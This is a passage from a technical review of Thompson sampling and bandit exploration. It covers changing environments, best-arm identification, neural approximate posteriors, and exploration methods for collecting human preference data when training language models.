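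The horizon may be uncertain. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays while waiting for friends. If the gambler expects fewer plays than there are arms, settling on the best of the first few arms is better than continuing to explore.

### Information that expires

New information also has little value if the environment changes before the gambler can use it. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two coins, where heads pays a dollar. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but before each toss there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with a new one chosen the same way.

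The best plan is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents per toss. Thompson sampling draws a success rate of 0 or 1 for the second coin, with nearly equal probability, and tosses that coin whenever the draw is 1. It therefore earns at most 75 cents per toss on average. Tossing the second coin reveals its success rate, but the coin will probably have been replaced before the next toss. Thompson sampling models the replacements correctly here, so outdated beliefs do not cause the loss.

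Over a long horizon, trying the second coin would be worthwhile only if coins lasted more than about 99 tosses on average. A gambler who finds a coin that always lands heads gains only one cent per toss over the first coin, and eventually loses 99 cents when a replacement lands tails.

Many methods for changing environments give old rewards less weight, drop them after a while or restart when they detect a change. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods improve the estimates of current rewards but do not account for how long new information will last. They propose predictive sampling, which draws a possible sequence of future rewards instead of current averages. It then calculates each action's expected current reward given that sequence, and takes the action with the highest value.

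In the coin example, even a future in which the second coin keeps landing heads raises that coin's current probability of heads to about 0.51 at most, so predictive sampling always tosses the first coin. If the coins never changed, the future results would reveal the present coin exactly, and predictive sampling would be the same as Thompson sampling.

Predictive sampling outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment that Liu and colleagues simulated. Predictive sampling can be computed exactly for some Gaussian problems, but the logistic problems they studied required an approximation. Their general regret bound depends on a modified information ratio. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, note that Liu and colleagues bounded this ratio only for one environment with success-or-failure arms, and that other settings need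 more research.

### When exploration is unnecessary

Thompson sampling gives up immediate reward for information, which is wasteful if the same information arrives anyway. A small investor can see the return on every share, whether or not she owns it. Suppose the posterior gives share A a 70% chance of being better than share B. Thompson sampling buys B 30% of the time and learns nothing extra by doing so. Acting greedily yields the same data and has the higher expected return at every decision.

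Varied contexts can have a similar effect even if the decision-maker sees only the chosen action's reward. Suppose a café promotes one of two drinks each day, and the reward is the drink's unknown coefficient times z, the day's temperature relative to the average. If the estimated coefficients are 0.4 and 0.1, a café that chooses greedily promotes the first drink on warm days and the second on cold days, so it keeps collecting data on both without trying to explore.

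This stops working if z can only be 0 or 1. On days when z is 0, neither drink's reward depends on its coefficient, and on the other days a café that chooses greedily always promotes the first drink. If the second drink's coefficient is really 0.6, the café may never find out. Greedy choice can also keep passing over an underrated drink if each drink has its own unknown baseline popularity, because the temperature may then change too little to make that drink look better.

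Bastani and Bayati (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that with two arms, greedy choice attains the best possible growth rate of regret if the contexts vary enough, a condition they call covariate diversity. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that for linear rewards, under its own diversity conditions, greedy choice almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate that any algorithm can achieve on the same problem.

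Bastani and Bayati propose Greedy-First for designers who don't know whether the contexts are varied enough. It uses the contexts and rewards observed so far to decide whether to stay greedy or start exploring. In their simulations, it explored less than Thompson sampling and performed better. They add that avoiding exploration is especially valuable where it is costly or unethical, as it can be in clinical trials.

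### When only the final choice counts

Some experiments exist only to choose an action for later use. An engineer might test several designs in a simulator, where a bad result harms nobody, and then build the best one. Rewards during the test do not matter, but Thompson sampling still chooses each design to maximize reward under the sampled model. Once the posterior gives one design a high probability of being best, nearly all the trials go to that design and provide little information about the alternatives.

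For example, suppose two designs each succeed about half the time, and the engineer has 1,000 trials. If each design gets 500, the standard error of the estimated difference between their success rates is 0.032. If one gets 950 and the other 50, it is 0.073, more than twice as large.

*Top-two Thompson sampling*, described in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), divides the trials among the arms differently. It draws a model from the posterior and finds that model's best arm, the leader. With probability β, it plays the leader. Otherwise, it keeps drawing models until one has a different best arm, the challenger, and plays that arm.

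The table shows the effect for three arms with β = 1/2.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of being best | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of trials under Thompson sampling | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Share of trials under top-two sampling | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The method uses half the trials to check the alternatives, mostly the more plausible one. It would be a poor choice if the rewards during the test mattered, because it never stops playing challengers, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon.

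If the leader has a 99.9% chance of being best, the method needs 1,000 draws on average to find a challenger. With an ensemble whose members all favour the same arm, it would never find one.

*Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) uses top-two sampling to choose a public health strategy. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to rewards with any bounded distribution. Earlier guarantees for stopping at a chosen level of confidence covered only Gaussian arms with known variances. The paper also shows that the leader can be the arm with the best results so far instead of one chosen by a random draw.

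Ordinary Thompson sampling still finds a good arm eventually. Russo and Van Roy prove that the expected regret of the best final choice is at most the cumulative regret divided by the number of decisions. For ten arms and 10,000 decisions, the earlier bound of 339 on cumulative regret therefore limits the expected regret of that choice to 0.034.

### Which problems suit Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling works best when trying the actions that might be best is an efficient way to find the best one. It is also best suited to problems where there is enough time to use what it learns, the environment does not change too quickly, the rewards earned during learning matter, and the decision-maker has to try an action to learn about it.

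A website that chooses among ten long-running advertisements for a million similar visitors meets all these conditions. If it had 100,000 advertisements and only 10,000 visitors, it would do better to settle for a good one. If each advertisement ran for only a few minutes, the site would have little time to benefit from exploring. If it planned to run a short test and then use the winner for years, top-two sampling would be more suitable.

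A problem that fails one of these conditions does not always need a different method, because the loss may be small. In the revealing-action problem with three ordinary actions instead of 100, Thompson sampling loses 1 on average, while starting with the extra action loses 0.69.

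## Results on simulated bandit problems

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true average rewards and can measure regret directly instead of bounding it. But the experimenter also chooses the prior, the rival methods and the horizon, and any of these choices can change which method has the lowest regret.

### Recommending lists of items

In 2017, Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each visitor a list of items, such as search results. The visitor reads the list from the top, clicks the first attractive item and leaves. Each item k attracts a visitor with probability θₖ, independently of the others, so a list gets a click with probability

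1 − ∏ₖ (1 − θₖ),

where the product runs over the items in the list. A click is a reward of 1. It also tells the site that the clicked item was attractive and the items above it were not, but nothing about the items below it.

In the main version, the site has 1,000 items and shows 100 at a time. The attraction probabilities come from a Beta(1,40) distribution, which has a mean of 0.024. Russo and colleagues generated 1,000 such problems and ran each method on each problem for 20,000 visitors. Thompson sampling draws an attraction probability for every item and shows the 100 items with the highest draws. The rival upper-confidence method shows the 100 items with the highest scores, where an item's score for visitor t is

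posterior mean + c√(1.5 ln t/(α + β)),

and α and β are the parameters of the item's posterior. The standard method sets c to 1, and setting c to 0 gives greedy choice. Russo and colleagues also tried ten values in between.

| Cumulative regret | 1,000 items, lists of 100 | 50 items, lists of 10 | 1,000 items, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 71.5 | 183.4 | 82.5 |
| Upper-confidence method, best c | 115.3 (c = 0.05) | 159.6 (c = 0.1) | 101.6 (c = 0) |
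| Greedy choice | 135.4 | 333.7 | 101.6 |
| Upper-confidence method, c = 1 | 1,222.8 | 711.1 | 1,277.0 |

With 1,000 items, the standard upper-confidence method does little better than choosing lists at random, which would lose about 1,690 clicks. Random lists would give each item about 750 views, and the method's bonus after that many views would still be 0.14, nearly six times the average attraction probability. The method therefore mostly shows whichever items have the fewest views. Russo and colleagues explain that it scores all 100 items in a list at once as if each were as attractive as the data allow. Thompson sampling draws each item separately, so high and low draws largely cancel out.

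With 50 items, the tuned upper-confidence method beats Thompson sampling, but only if c is close to the best value. Its regret is 205.9 at c = 0.05 and 190.5 at c = 0.2, both higher than Thompson sampling's 183.4. Russo and colleagues found the best c by simulating the same kind of problem over the same horizon, which a website could do only if it already knew what its visitors were like. They suggest that the upper-confidence method does worse with more items because it sets a separate range for each item, which allows combinations of values that are jointly implausible.

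In the last column, every method starts from a uniform prior, under which the average item attracts half of all visitors. This raises Thompson sampling's regret by only 15% but lowers that of greedy choice. Russo and colleagues call the second result puzzling and suggest that the wrong prior makes greedy choice usefully optimistic. The numbers fit this explanation. The hundredth-best item has an attraction probability of about 0.056, and under a uniform prior an item needs 16 views without a click before its estimate falls that low. Greedy choice therefore tests each item fairly before dropping it. Under the correct prior, by contrast, an item with one click in its first 40 views ranks above every item that nobody has viewed.

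The better methods differ little in absolute terms. With 1,000 items, Thompson sampling loses 0.4% of the possible clicks and greedy choice loses 0.7%, because almost any reasonable list of 100 items contains something attractive.

### Other simulations in the tutorial

Russo and colleagues also simulated a shop that chooses which of six products to offer, where each product can raise or lower demand for the others. The best fixed rate of random exploration was 7%, but a rate of 9/(9 + t) at decision t did better. Thompson sampling had lower regret than both without tuning, although it started with the same prior used to generate the problems.

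In another simulation, the arms' success rates drifted over time. Ordinary Thompson sampling got worse as its old data became misleading. A modified version, which moved each arm's Beta parameters 1% of the way back to the prior at every decision, kept performing reasonably well. It too had an advantage, because the simulated success rates drifted in exactly the way its update assumed.

Russo and colleagues could compare approximate samplers with exact ones on problems with a known posterior. On a bandit with three success-or-failure arms, a Laplace approximation and a bootstrap performed about as well as exact Thompson sampling, though the Laplace approximation was slightly behind. These posteriors are simple, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks.

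### An ensemble of thirty networks

For neural networks, the tutorial uses a problem from Lu and Van Roy. A random network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units determines the average reward of each of 100 actions. The agent trains an ensemble of similar networks on the noisy rewards it observes. Thirty members were enough for very good performance, and the ensemble beat epsilon-greedy even with the best exploration-rate schedule that Russo and colleagues could find.

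Lu and Van Roy also tested dropout, which switches off random units in a network so that each prediction comes from a different part of it. Dropout performed worse than epsilon-greedy. On a simpler problem, where a single unit produced the average rewards, ten models were enough to beat the best epsilon-greedy method, and fifty reduced the regret per decision by orders of magnitude.

Nobody can run exact Thompson sampling on the network problem, so the experiment does not show how closely a thirty-member ensemble approximates it. The setup also favoured the ensemble, because its members' initial weights came from the same distribution as the true network's weights and its training noise had the same variance as the reward noise.

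Small ensembles can look better than large ones in short runs because the agent explores less. This raises early rewards but makes the agent more likely to settle on an inferior action. For the gambler with three arms, there is a 0.55 probability that arm 3 is not the best arm in any of three models drawn from the posterior. The gambler then always pulls arm 1 and at first earns about 0.03 more successes per decision than under Thompson sampling. But the gambler never finds out whether arm 3 is better, and so loses an average of 0.017 successes on every later decision. The small ensemble would therefore look better after ten decisions but worse after a thousand.

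### Approximate posteriors on eight datasets

*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared more than fifty versions of Thompson sampling and simpler methods on contextual bandit problems made from eight datasets. In one problem, the context describes a mushroom and the agent decides whether to eat it. Eating a safe mushroom earns a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one earns 5 or −35 with equal probability, and leaving the mushroom earns 0. In others, the agent has to identify the type of forest on a piece of land or the state of a space shuttle's radiator system, and it learns only whether its answer was right.

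They also designed an artificial problem, the wheel bandit, to make exploration necessary. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. The first of five actions always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that when the point lies further than δ from the centre, one of them gives about 50. The quarter of the disc that contains the point determines which one. At δ = 0.5, 75% of the points lie in the outer ring, but at δ = 0.95 fewer than 10% do.

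The table shows average regret over 50 runs as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. All neural methods use networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and settings that Riquelme and colleagues chose by hand. The mean rank is a method's average position among all versions they tested, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean rank | Shuttle | Forest | Wheel, δ = 0.5 | Wheel, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
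| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| Network, exact posterior for last layer | 22.0 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 1.1 | 11.4 |
| Ten bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 102.6 |
| One network, epsilon-greedy | 23.6 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 5.2 | 85.4 |
| One network, greedy | 28.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 104.7 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 43.8 | 108.2 |
| Variational inference | 39.8 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 8.4 | 102.4 |

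A linear model with an exact posterior had the best average rank, even though the shuttle problem is clearly not linear. Mean-field variational inference ranked well below a greedy network with no exploration.

To find out why, Riquelme and colleagues applied variational inference to a linear model, where they could calculate both the exact posterior and the best approximation of this type. Most of the extra regret came from stopping training early, and much less from the approximation itself. An agent that makes thousands of decisions cannot train to completion before each one, so its uncertainty estimates are always unfinished. Computing the exact posterior for the last layer alone avoids this problem, because a formula gives that posterior for whatever features the network has learned so far.

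The wheel bandit tests whether a method keeps trying actions that look inferior. Every method starts by taking each action three times. At δ = 0.95, there is a 74% chance that none of these early trials produces the large reward. In that case, the first action looks best everywhere, and a greedy network keeps choosing it. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the ten bootstrapped networks failed because they mostly agreed with one another. These networks had no prior functions, so they could differ only because of their starting weights, the resampled data and the randomness of training. The two methods with an exact posterior still varied their predictions for the outer ring and eventually found the large reward.

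Some of the real datasets needed little exploration. On the forest problem, the greedy network had lower regret than the last-layer method, and Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of gradient descent often provided enough exploration by itself. Good results on such datasets are therefore weak evidence that a method can explore.

The methods' ranks also depended on their settings. Dropout's mean rank improved from 30.5 to 20.3 after Riquelme and colleagues tuned it on the mushroom problem. The last-layer method improved less, from 22.0 to 17.4 with its best settings.

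### The cost of ignoring correlations

Riquelme and colleagues also tested two linear samplers that ignore correlations between coefficients. One keeps each coefficient's correct variance, and the other uses the smaller variances that mean-field variational inference would give.

On the forest problem, which has 54 features, the exact posterior and the version with smaller variances both had 34.4% of the regret of random choice. The version with the correct variances had 95.5%. Each of its coefficients had the right distribution on its own, but the sampled models included combinations of coefficients that the data had already ruled out. With many features, the agent explored too much in many directions at once. In a simulation with 20 linear arms, the version with smaller variances beat the exact posterior.

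### A simpler rule and its baselines

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Deep Bandits Show-Off*, used seven of these datasets to test a method that trains one network instead of keeping a distribution over models. For each action, the method records n, the number of times the agent has taken that action, and τ², the average squared error of the network's predictions for it. At each decision, it draws a value for every action from a Gaussian with mean equal to the network's prediction and variance τ²/n, then takes the action with the highest value. A second version adds a bonus based on τ²/n instead of drawing at random.

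Some version of this rule had the lowest regret on each of the seven datasets. The last-layer method had 32% more regret on average than the neural version with random draws, and took more than ten times as long to run. The rule is limited because τ²/n is the same in every context, so an action tried many times near the centre of the wheel also counts as well understood in the outer ring. The neural version with random draws still did best on most wheel problems, but the last-layer method did better at δ = 0.99, where only 2% of contexts lie in the outer ring.

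The comparison has weak baselines. On the shuttle problem, Zhu and Rigotti report that an epsilon-greedy network had 40.2% of the regret of random choice, while Riquelme and colleagues had measured 2.1%. On the forest problem, the figures are 88.9% and 27.4%, respectively. Both papers describe the same method on the same problems, so the difference must come from the settings or the implementation. Zhu and Rigotti also left out the bootstrapped networks, which had 26.2% on the forest problem in 2018, slightly better than the 27.5% for the new rule with random draws. The new rule therefore ranks first on all seven datasets only among the methods they ran.

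### Scores for joint predictions

*The Neural Testbed* tests the quality of a model's uncertainty directly, whereas bandit experiments test it only indirectly. Random networks generate its problems. Each network takes two inputs, has two hidden layers of 50 units and assigns probabilities to two labels. A method trains on labelled examples and then predicts either one new label or ten labels together. The method's loss is the average divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities.

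| Method | Loss for one label | Loss for ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble without prior functions | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

All the methods have almost the same loss for one label and classify about 79% of examples correctly. A single network predicts the ten labels independently, so its loss for ten is roughly ten times its loss for one. A method can do better if its predictions for the ten labels vary together in the right way. The hypermodel reduced the loss for ten labels by 19% compared with the single network, and the ensemble with prior functions reduced it by 26%.

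The two ensembles are identical except that one has prior functions, which made the most difference when there were few training examples. The ensemble without them was hardly better than a single network. The lack of prior functions may also partly explain why the bootstrapped networks failed on the wheel bandit. Langevin sampling had the lowest loss but needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

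Osband and colleagues later added the epinet, which gave better joint predictions than the other methods they compared, including ensembles with prior functions, and took less computation.

### The epinet in decision problems

*The Neural Testbed* had found that joint predictions were related to regret, while marginal predictions were not. In 2023, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated this test with the epinet included. The bandit problem had 1,000 actions, each described by 100 numbers, and a random network determined each action's probability of success. Each agent made 50,000 decisions and took one gradient step after each. The results were averages over 30 runs.

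The epinet had the lowest total regret of six methods throughout the run. It beat large ensembles while using orders of magnitude less computation. The correlation between performance on the bandit and accuracy on the Neural Testbed was −0.01 for marginal predictions (90% interval −0.23 to 0.21) and 0.73 for joint predictions (90% interval 0.65 to 0.81).

A correlation of 0.73 means joint accuracy accounts for about half the variation in performance. But the data points are repeated runs of the same six methods, so the narrow interval is weak evidence of how a seventh method would perform. Methods with good joint predictions also tended to have prior functions, which could help exploration in ways the test does not measure.

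The experimenters then used reinforcement-learning tasks, in which actions affect later situations. These tasks were designed to test separate abilities, such as exploration, memory and coping with noise. The epinet again performed about as well as large ensembles with prior functions and used far less computation. The methods differed most on a set of exploration tasks called DeepSea, where only the epinet and these ensembles could consistently solve the large versions.

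Hypermodels explored better than single networks, dropout or ensembles without prior functions, but they failed on the hardest exploration tasks. They had done better relative to ensembles in the simulation by Dwaracherla and colleagues, where the design already reflected the independence of the arms. The reinforcement-learning tasks had no comparable structure to build into the design.

The epinet was less robust than other methods to changes in the scale of the rewards, which is consistent with its sensitivity to the size of the prior function. The agents with prior functions set this size by first taking 100 random actions and using the results to rescale their prior functions.

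### Matched priors and small networks

In many of these simulations, the agent has more information than it would in practice. The Neural Testbed generates its problems with networks of the same design as those the agents train. In the 2023 bandit, the networks inside the epinet's prior function came from the same distribution as the network that produced the rewards, so the agent started with a nearly correct prior. Nobody has such a prior for the behaviour of real customers.

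Two further tests make it less likely that the match fully explains the results. *The Neural Testbed* reports that the results changed little when the generating networks had other widths or activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output). The relation between joint predictions and performance also held in the reinforcement-learning tasks, which do not come from random networks. But the first test used only small random networks, and the second used simple tasks built to isolate particular abilities.

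*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the Neural Testbed as a sanity check that uses small, artificial problems. A Laplace approximation failed this check by doing worse than the ordinary network it was based on, when it should have done at least as well. The paper leaves the cause for further research. Such a simple test can give reason to doubt a method, but doing well on it only justifies trying the method on harder problems.

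The networks are also tiny by current standards. The network that generated rewards in the 2023 bandit has about 7,700 weights, and the experiment code can run on ordinary cloud computers for less than ten dollars. The ranking of methods might differ for networks with billions of weights, where training takes longer and an agent can make fewer updates per decision.

In more recent simulations, it is also hard to tell whether a method has a better posterior or just explores less. Sun and colleagues' 2025 tests of small neural ensembles have this problem, as do Kakaria and colleagues' 2026 tests of correlated draws. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2025 by tuning exact Thompson sampling as well as their own method, but their result covers only one horizon and simple Gaussian arms. Tuning the spread of every sampler, including the exact one, and reporting several horizons could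 help distinguish between these explanations.

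## Language models trained on simulated human choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model usually generates the two responses at random. Each choice takes a person's time, so researchers have asked whether a bandit method could pick more useful pairs.

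### Learning from pairs

In bandit terms, the prompt is the context and each possible response is an action. The learner never sees a reward, only which response won. Most experiments assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which a response with reward r beats one with reward r′ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r − r′))).

A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so the choices provide information only about differences in reward.

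*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this problem. A chatbot that asks its users to compare responses should show them two good ones, because the users came for an answer. Regret therefore counts both responses. A company that pays annotators can show them poor responses, because only the final language model matters. The second version resembles the earlier case of an engineer testing designs in a simulator, where ordinary Thompson sampling spends too few trials on the alternatives.

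*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) proposed keeping an ensemble of language models and drawing one per prompt to write both responses. Storing several whole language models takes a lot of memory, and later experiments sampled an index for the reward model instead.

### Double Thompson sampling

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested double Thompson sampling, which draws two indices per prompt. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, first generates 100 candidate responses. The reward model is an ensemble of ten small networks that all take as input the features Gemini Nano computes for a response. Double Thompson sampling then takes three steps.

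1. Draw one network and select the candidate it scores highest.
2. Draw another network and select its favourite. If this is the same response, draw again, up to 30 times.
3. If no draw produces a different response, pick the second one uniformly at random.

Suppose six of the ten networks rank response A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. The rater then sees A and B 71% of the time, A and C 22% of the time, and B and C 8% of the time. The other 97 candidates do not appear, because no network ranks any of them first. The second draw corresponds to the challenger in top-two Thompson sampling, and the random pick in step 3 handles the case where all ten networks rank the same response first.

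The experiment compared this method with three others. Passive exploration shows two random responses. Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours high-scoring responses. Infomax draws 30 indices, calculates each pair's choice probability under each index, and shows the pair whose probability varies most across the indices.

Dwaracherla and colleagues simulated the raters with a larger model, Gemini Pro, which they had trained on a public set of human choices. It predicted about 75% of held-out choices correctly. To score a method, they used its final reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average probability, over 2,048 prompts, that the simulator prefers that response to a single random one.

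Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. It needed about a tenth as many choices to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Boltzmann exploration did best at low temperatures, where it is nearly greedy, but its win rate was still much lower. Increasing the ensemble beyond about ten networks brought little improvement.

In one example, the simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 choices, Boltzmann exploration still favoured the second response. The ensemble also favoured the second at times, but its range of predicted probabilities for the first always included values above one half, and it eventually corrected the error. As in the Neural Testbed, the single reward model and the ensemble predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at joint predictions.

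Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it seeks information even when that information doesn't help find good responses. Suppose the networks agree that C and D are both poor but disagree about which is worse, so their estimates of C's chance of beating D range from 10% to 90%. For the two best candidates, A and B, the range is only 45% to 65%. Infomax shows C and D, although the answer cannot change which response the system would use.

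The experiment trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged. This made the comparison cleaner, but the system could never do better than the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, and all the win rates levelled off.

### Selecting the pair that divides the ensemble

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also trained the language model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The researchers used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected one choice per prompt. To simulate the raters, they used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.

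For each prompt, Gemma generates sixteen responses, which form 120 pairs. The reward model has one main head, a small network that turns Gemma's features into a score, and an ensemble of 100 further heads with prior functions. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the parameter count. The index z runs from 1 to 100, and each value gives a probability p(z) that the first response in a pair will win. The rater sees the pair for which p(z) has the highest variance across the 100 values of z.

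This rule uses the model index but is not Thompson sampling, because it never draws one model and acts greedily under that model. Asghari and colleagues call the rule information-directed exploration. Unlike information-directed sampling, it does not weigh regret against information, so it is closer to infomax.

Variance across the ensemble measures disagreement between the heads, which differs from uncertainty about a single rater's choice. If every head gives the first response a 50% chance, the ensemble predicts that raters are evenly split, and the variance is zero. If half the heads give it 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. The predicted probability that two raters both choose the first response is 0.25 when the heads agree and 0.41 when they disagree. This increase of 0.16 equals the variance, so the rule in effect selects the pair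 for which one rater's choice would be most informative about another's.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The response pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

After each batch of 64 choices, the algorithm updates the main head and Gemma's underlying features, then each of the 100 other heads. It then trains the language model using only the main head's scores. For a response Y compared with Y′, the training signal is

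p − ½ + ε,

where p is the main head's probability that Y wins. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so if p is 0.8, the two signals without ε are 0.3 and −0.3, which cancel out. The small constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, makes their sum positive. Without it, performance in online training rose and then collapsed, unless they lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier version of the model, both of which reduced the final performance.

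Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The simulator that made these choices also determined the win rate, by comparing the trained model's responses with the original Gemma's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

### Online updating and the index

Only part of the tenfold gain comes from the index. Offline training collects all its choices on responses from the original Gemma, then fits the reward model, then trains the language model. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that updates both models after every batch but picks two of the sixteen responses at random to show raters. The table lists the differences.

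| | Offline | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses come from | Original model | Latest model | Latest model |
| Affirmative nudge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pair shown to raters | Random | Random | Highest variance across 100 heads |

Comparing the first two methods shows the effect of online updating, including the nudge, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the index. The main head also changes from a linear function to a small network, but Asghari and colleagues report that this did not help the other methods. They conclude that online updating and exploration each bring a large gain, but the tenfold figure combines the two.

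Online training reduces the number of human choices needed but saves little computation. As described, the online methods generate about 2,048 responses for every 64 choices, compared with 256 for offline training. Reaching the same win rate therefore takes about 640,000 responses with information-directed exploration and 800,000 with offline training.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with one million choices matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

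win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

Small changes in b greatly change an extrapolation this long. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 choices, it can reach 1,000 at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as high for information-directed exploration as for offline training. With a ratio of 1.8, the gain would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but every curve in the 2024 experiment levelled off.

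The 2026 experiment did not include double Thompson sampling, so it does not show whether selecting by disagreement is better. In 2024, a very similar rule lost to double Thompson sampling in the long run. Selecting by disagreement may have succeeded in 2026 partly because the language model kept improving, which would make poor responses rarer among the sixteen candidates, so the rule would waste fewer choices on them. The 2026 ensemble also had ten times as many members and included prior functions.

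### Good responses and useful comparisons

Liu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which pair of responses to show while training language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise posts. All three rules used an ensemble of reward models. Double Thompson sampling showed the best responses during training, which is what a chatbot's users would want, but it produced the worst final model. Choosing the most uncertain pair showed the worst responses during training. The rule that produced the best final model selected the first response by Thompson sampling and the second as the opponent against which the outcome was most uncertain. With this rule, their system needed between a fifth and a half as many choices as passive exploration to reach the same win rates.

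They attribute the poor final result of double Thompson sampling to less exploration and to pairing responses of similar quality, which produce a weak training signal. Their system trained the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely without using a reward model's scores. The pair shown to the rater is therefore also the language model's training example. In the system of Asghari and colleagues, raters see the most informative pair, but much of the language model's training uses the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

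Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found an even larger difference. They generated responses with 30 language models, selected one pair per prompt and had another language model judge it. They used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on the resulting data, and separately trained a new reward model. The table shows the improvement in the language model's average score on four tests and in the reward model's score on one test. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

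| Pair shown to the judge | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best under one draw, worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It found good responses, as intended, but two good responses gave the model little to learn from. With the second draw changed to select the worst response instead of the best, it became one of the strongest methods. The effect depends partly on training with DPO. With two other training methods, double Thompson sampling and random selection both did much better, but only with large amounts of data.

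In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical that selecting pairs helps. Their method first picked the prompts where the language model's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. On models with up to seven billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per update, though it did prevent some training runs of one small model from collapsing. They suggest that random responses from a good language model are informative enough.

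Their method has no model index or ensemble, so the result is not direct evidence against Thompson sampling, but it does show that preferring large differences is not enough by itself. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, the responses came from 30 models of very different quality, so selection could help more.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation and weighs a Thompson-style rule against choosing the pair with the highest variance. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus for under-explored responses instead of sampling a model.

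### A language-model bandit with direct rewards

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, studied a simpler problem where a language model decides whether to publish users' comments. Publishing a toxic comment brings a large negative reward, while withholding any comment brings a neutral one. A model that chooses greedily can therefore get stuck withholding a harmless kind of comment.

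They added a layer to a pretrained language model to predict the reward of each action. Greedy choice had higher regret than three versions of Thompson sampling, which used dropout, a Laplace approximation and an epinet. Even dropout did better than greedy choice, although it had done badly on the wheel bandit and in the Neural Testbed. This is good evidence that some exploration was useful on this task, but weak evidence that the exploration needed an accurate posterior.

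### Regret bounds for learning from comparisons

The proofs for ordinary Thompson sampling do not directly cover comparisons, because the learner sees only which option won. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) proved a nearly optimal regret bound of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, for rewards that are linear in d features. Their algorithm adds an exploration term to the posterior, so it is not exact Thompson sampling.

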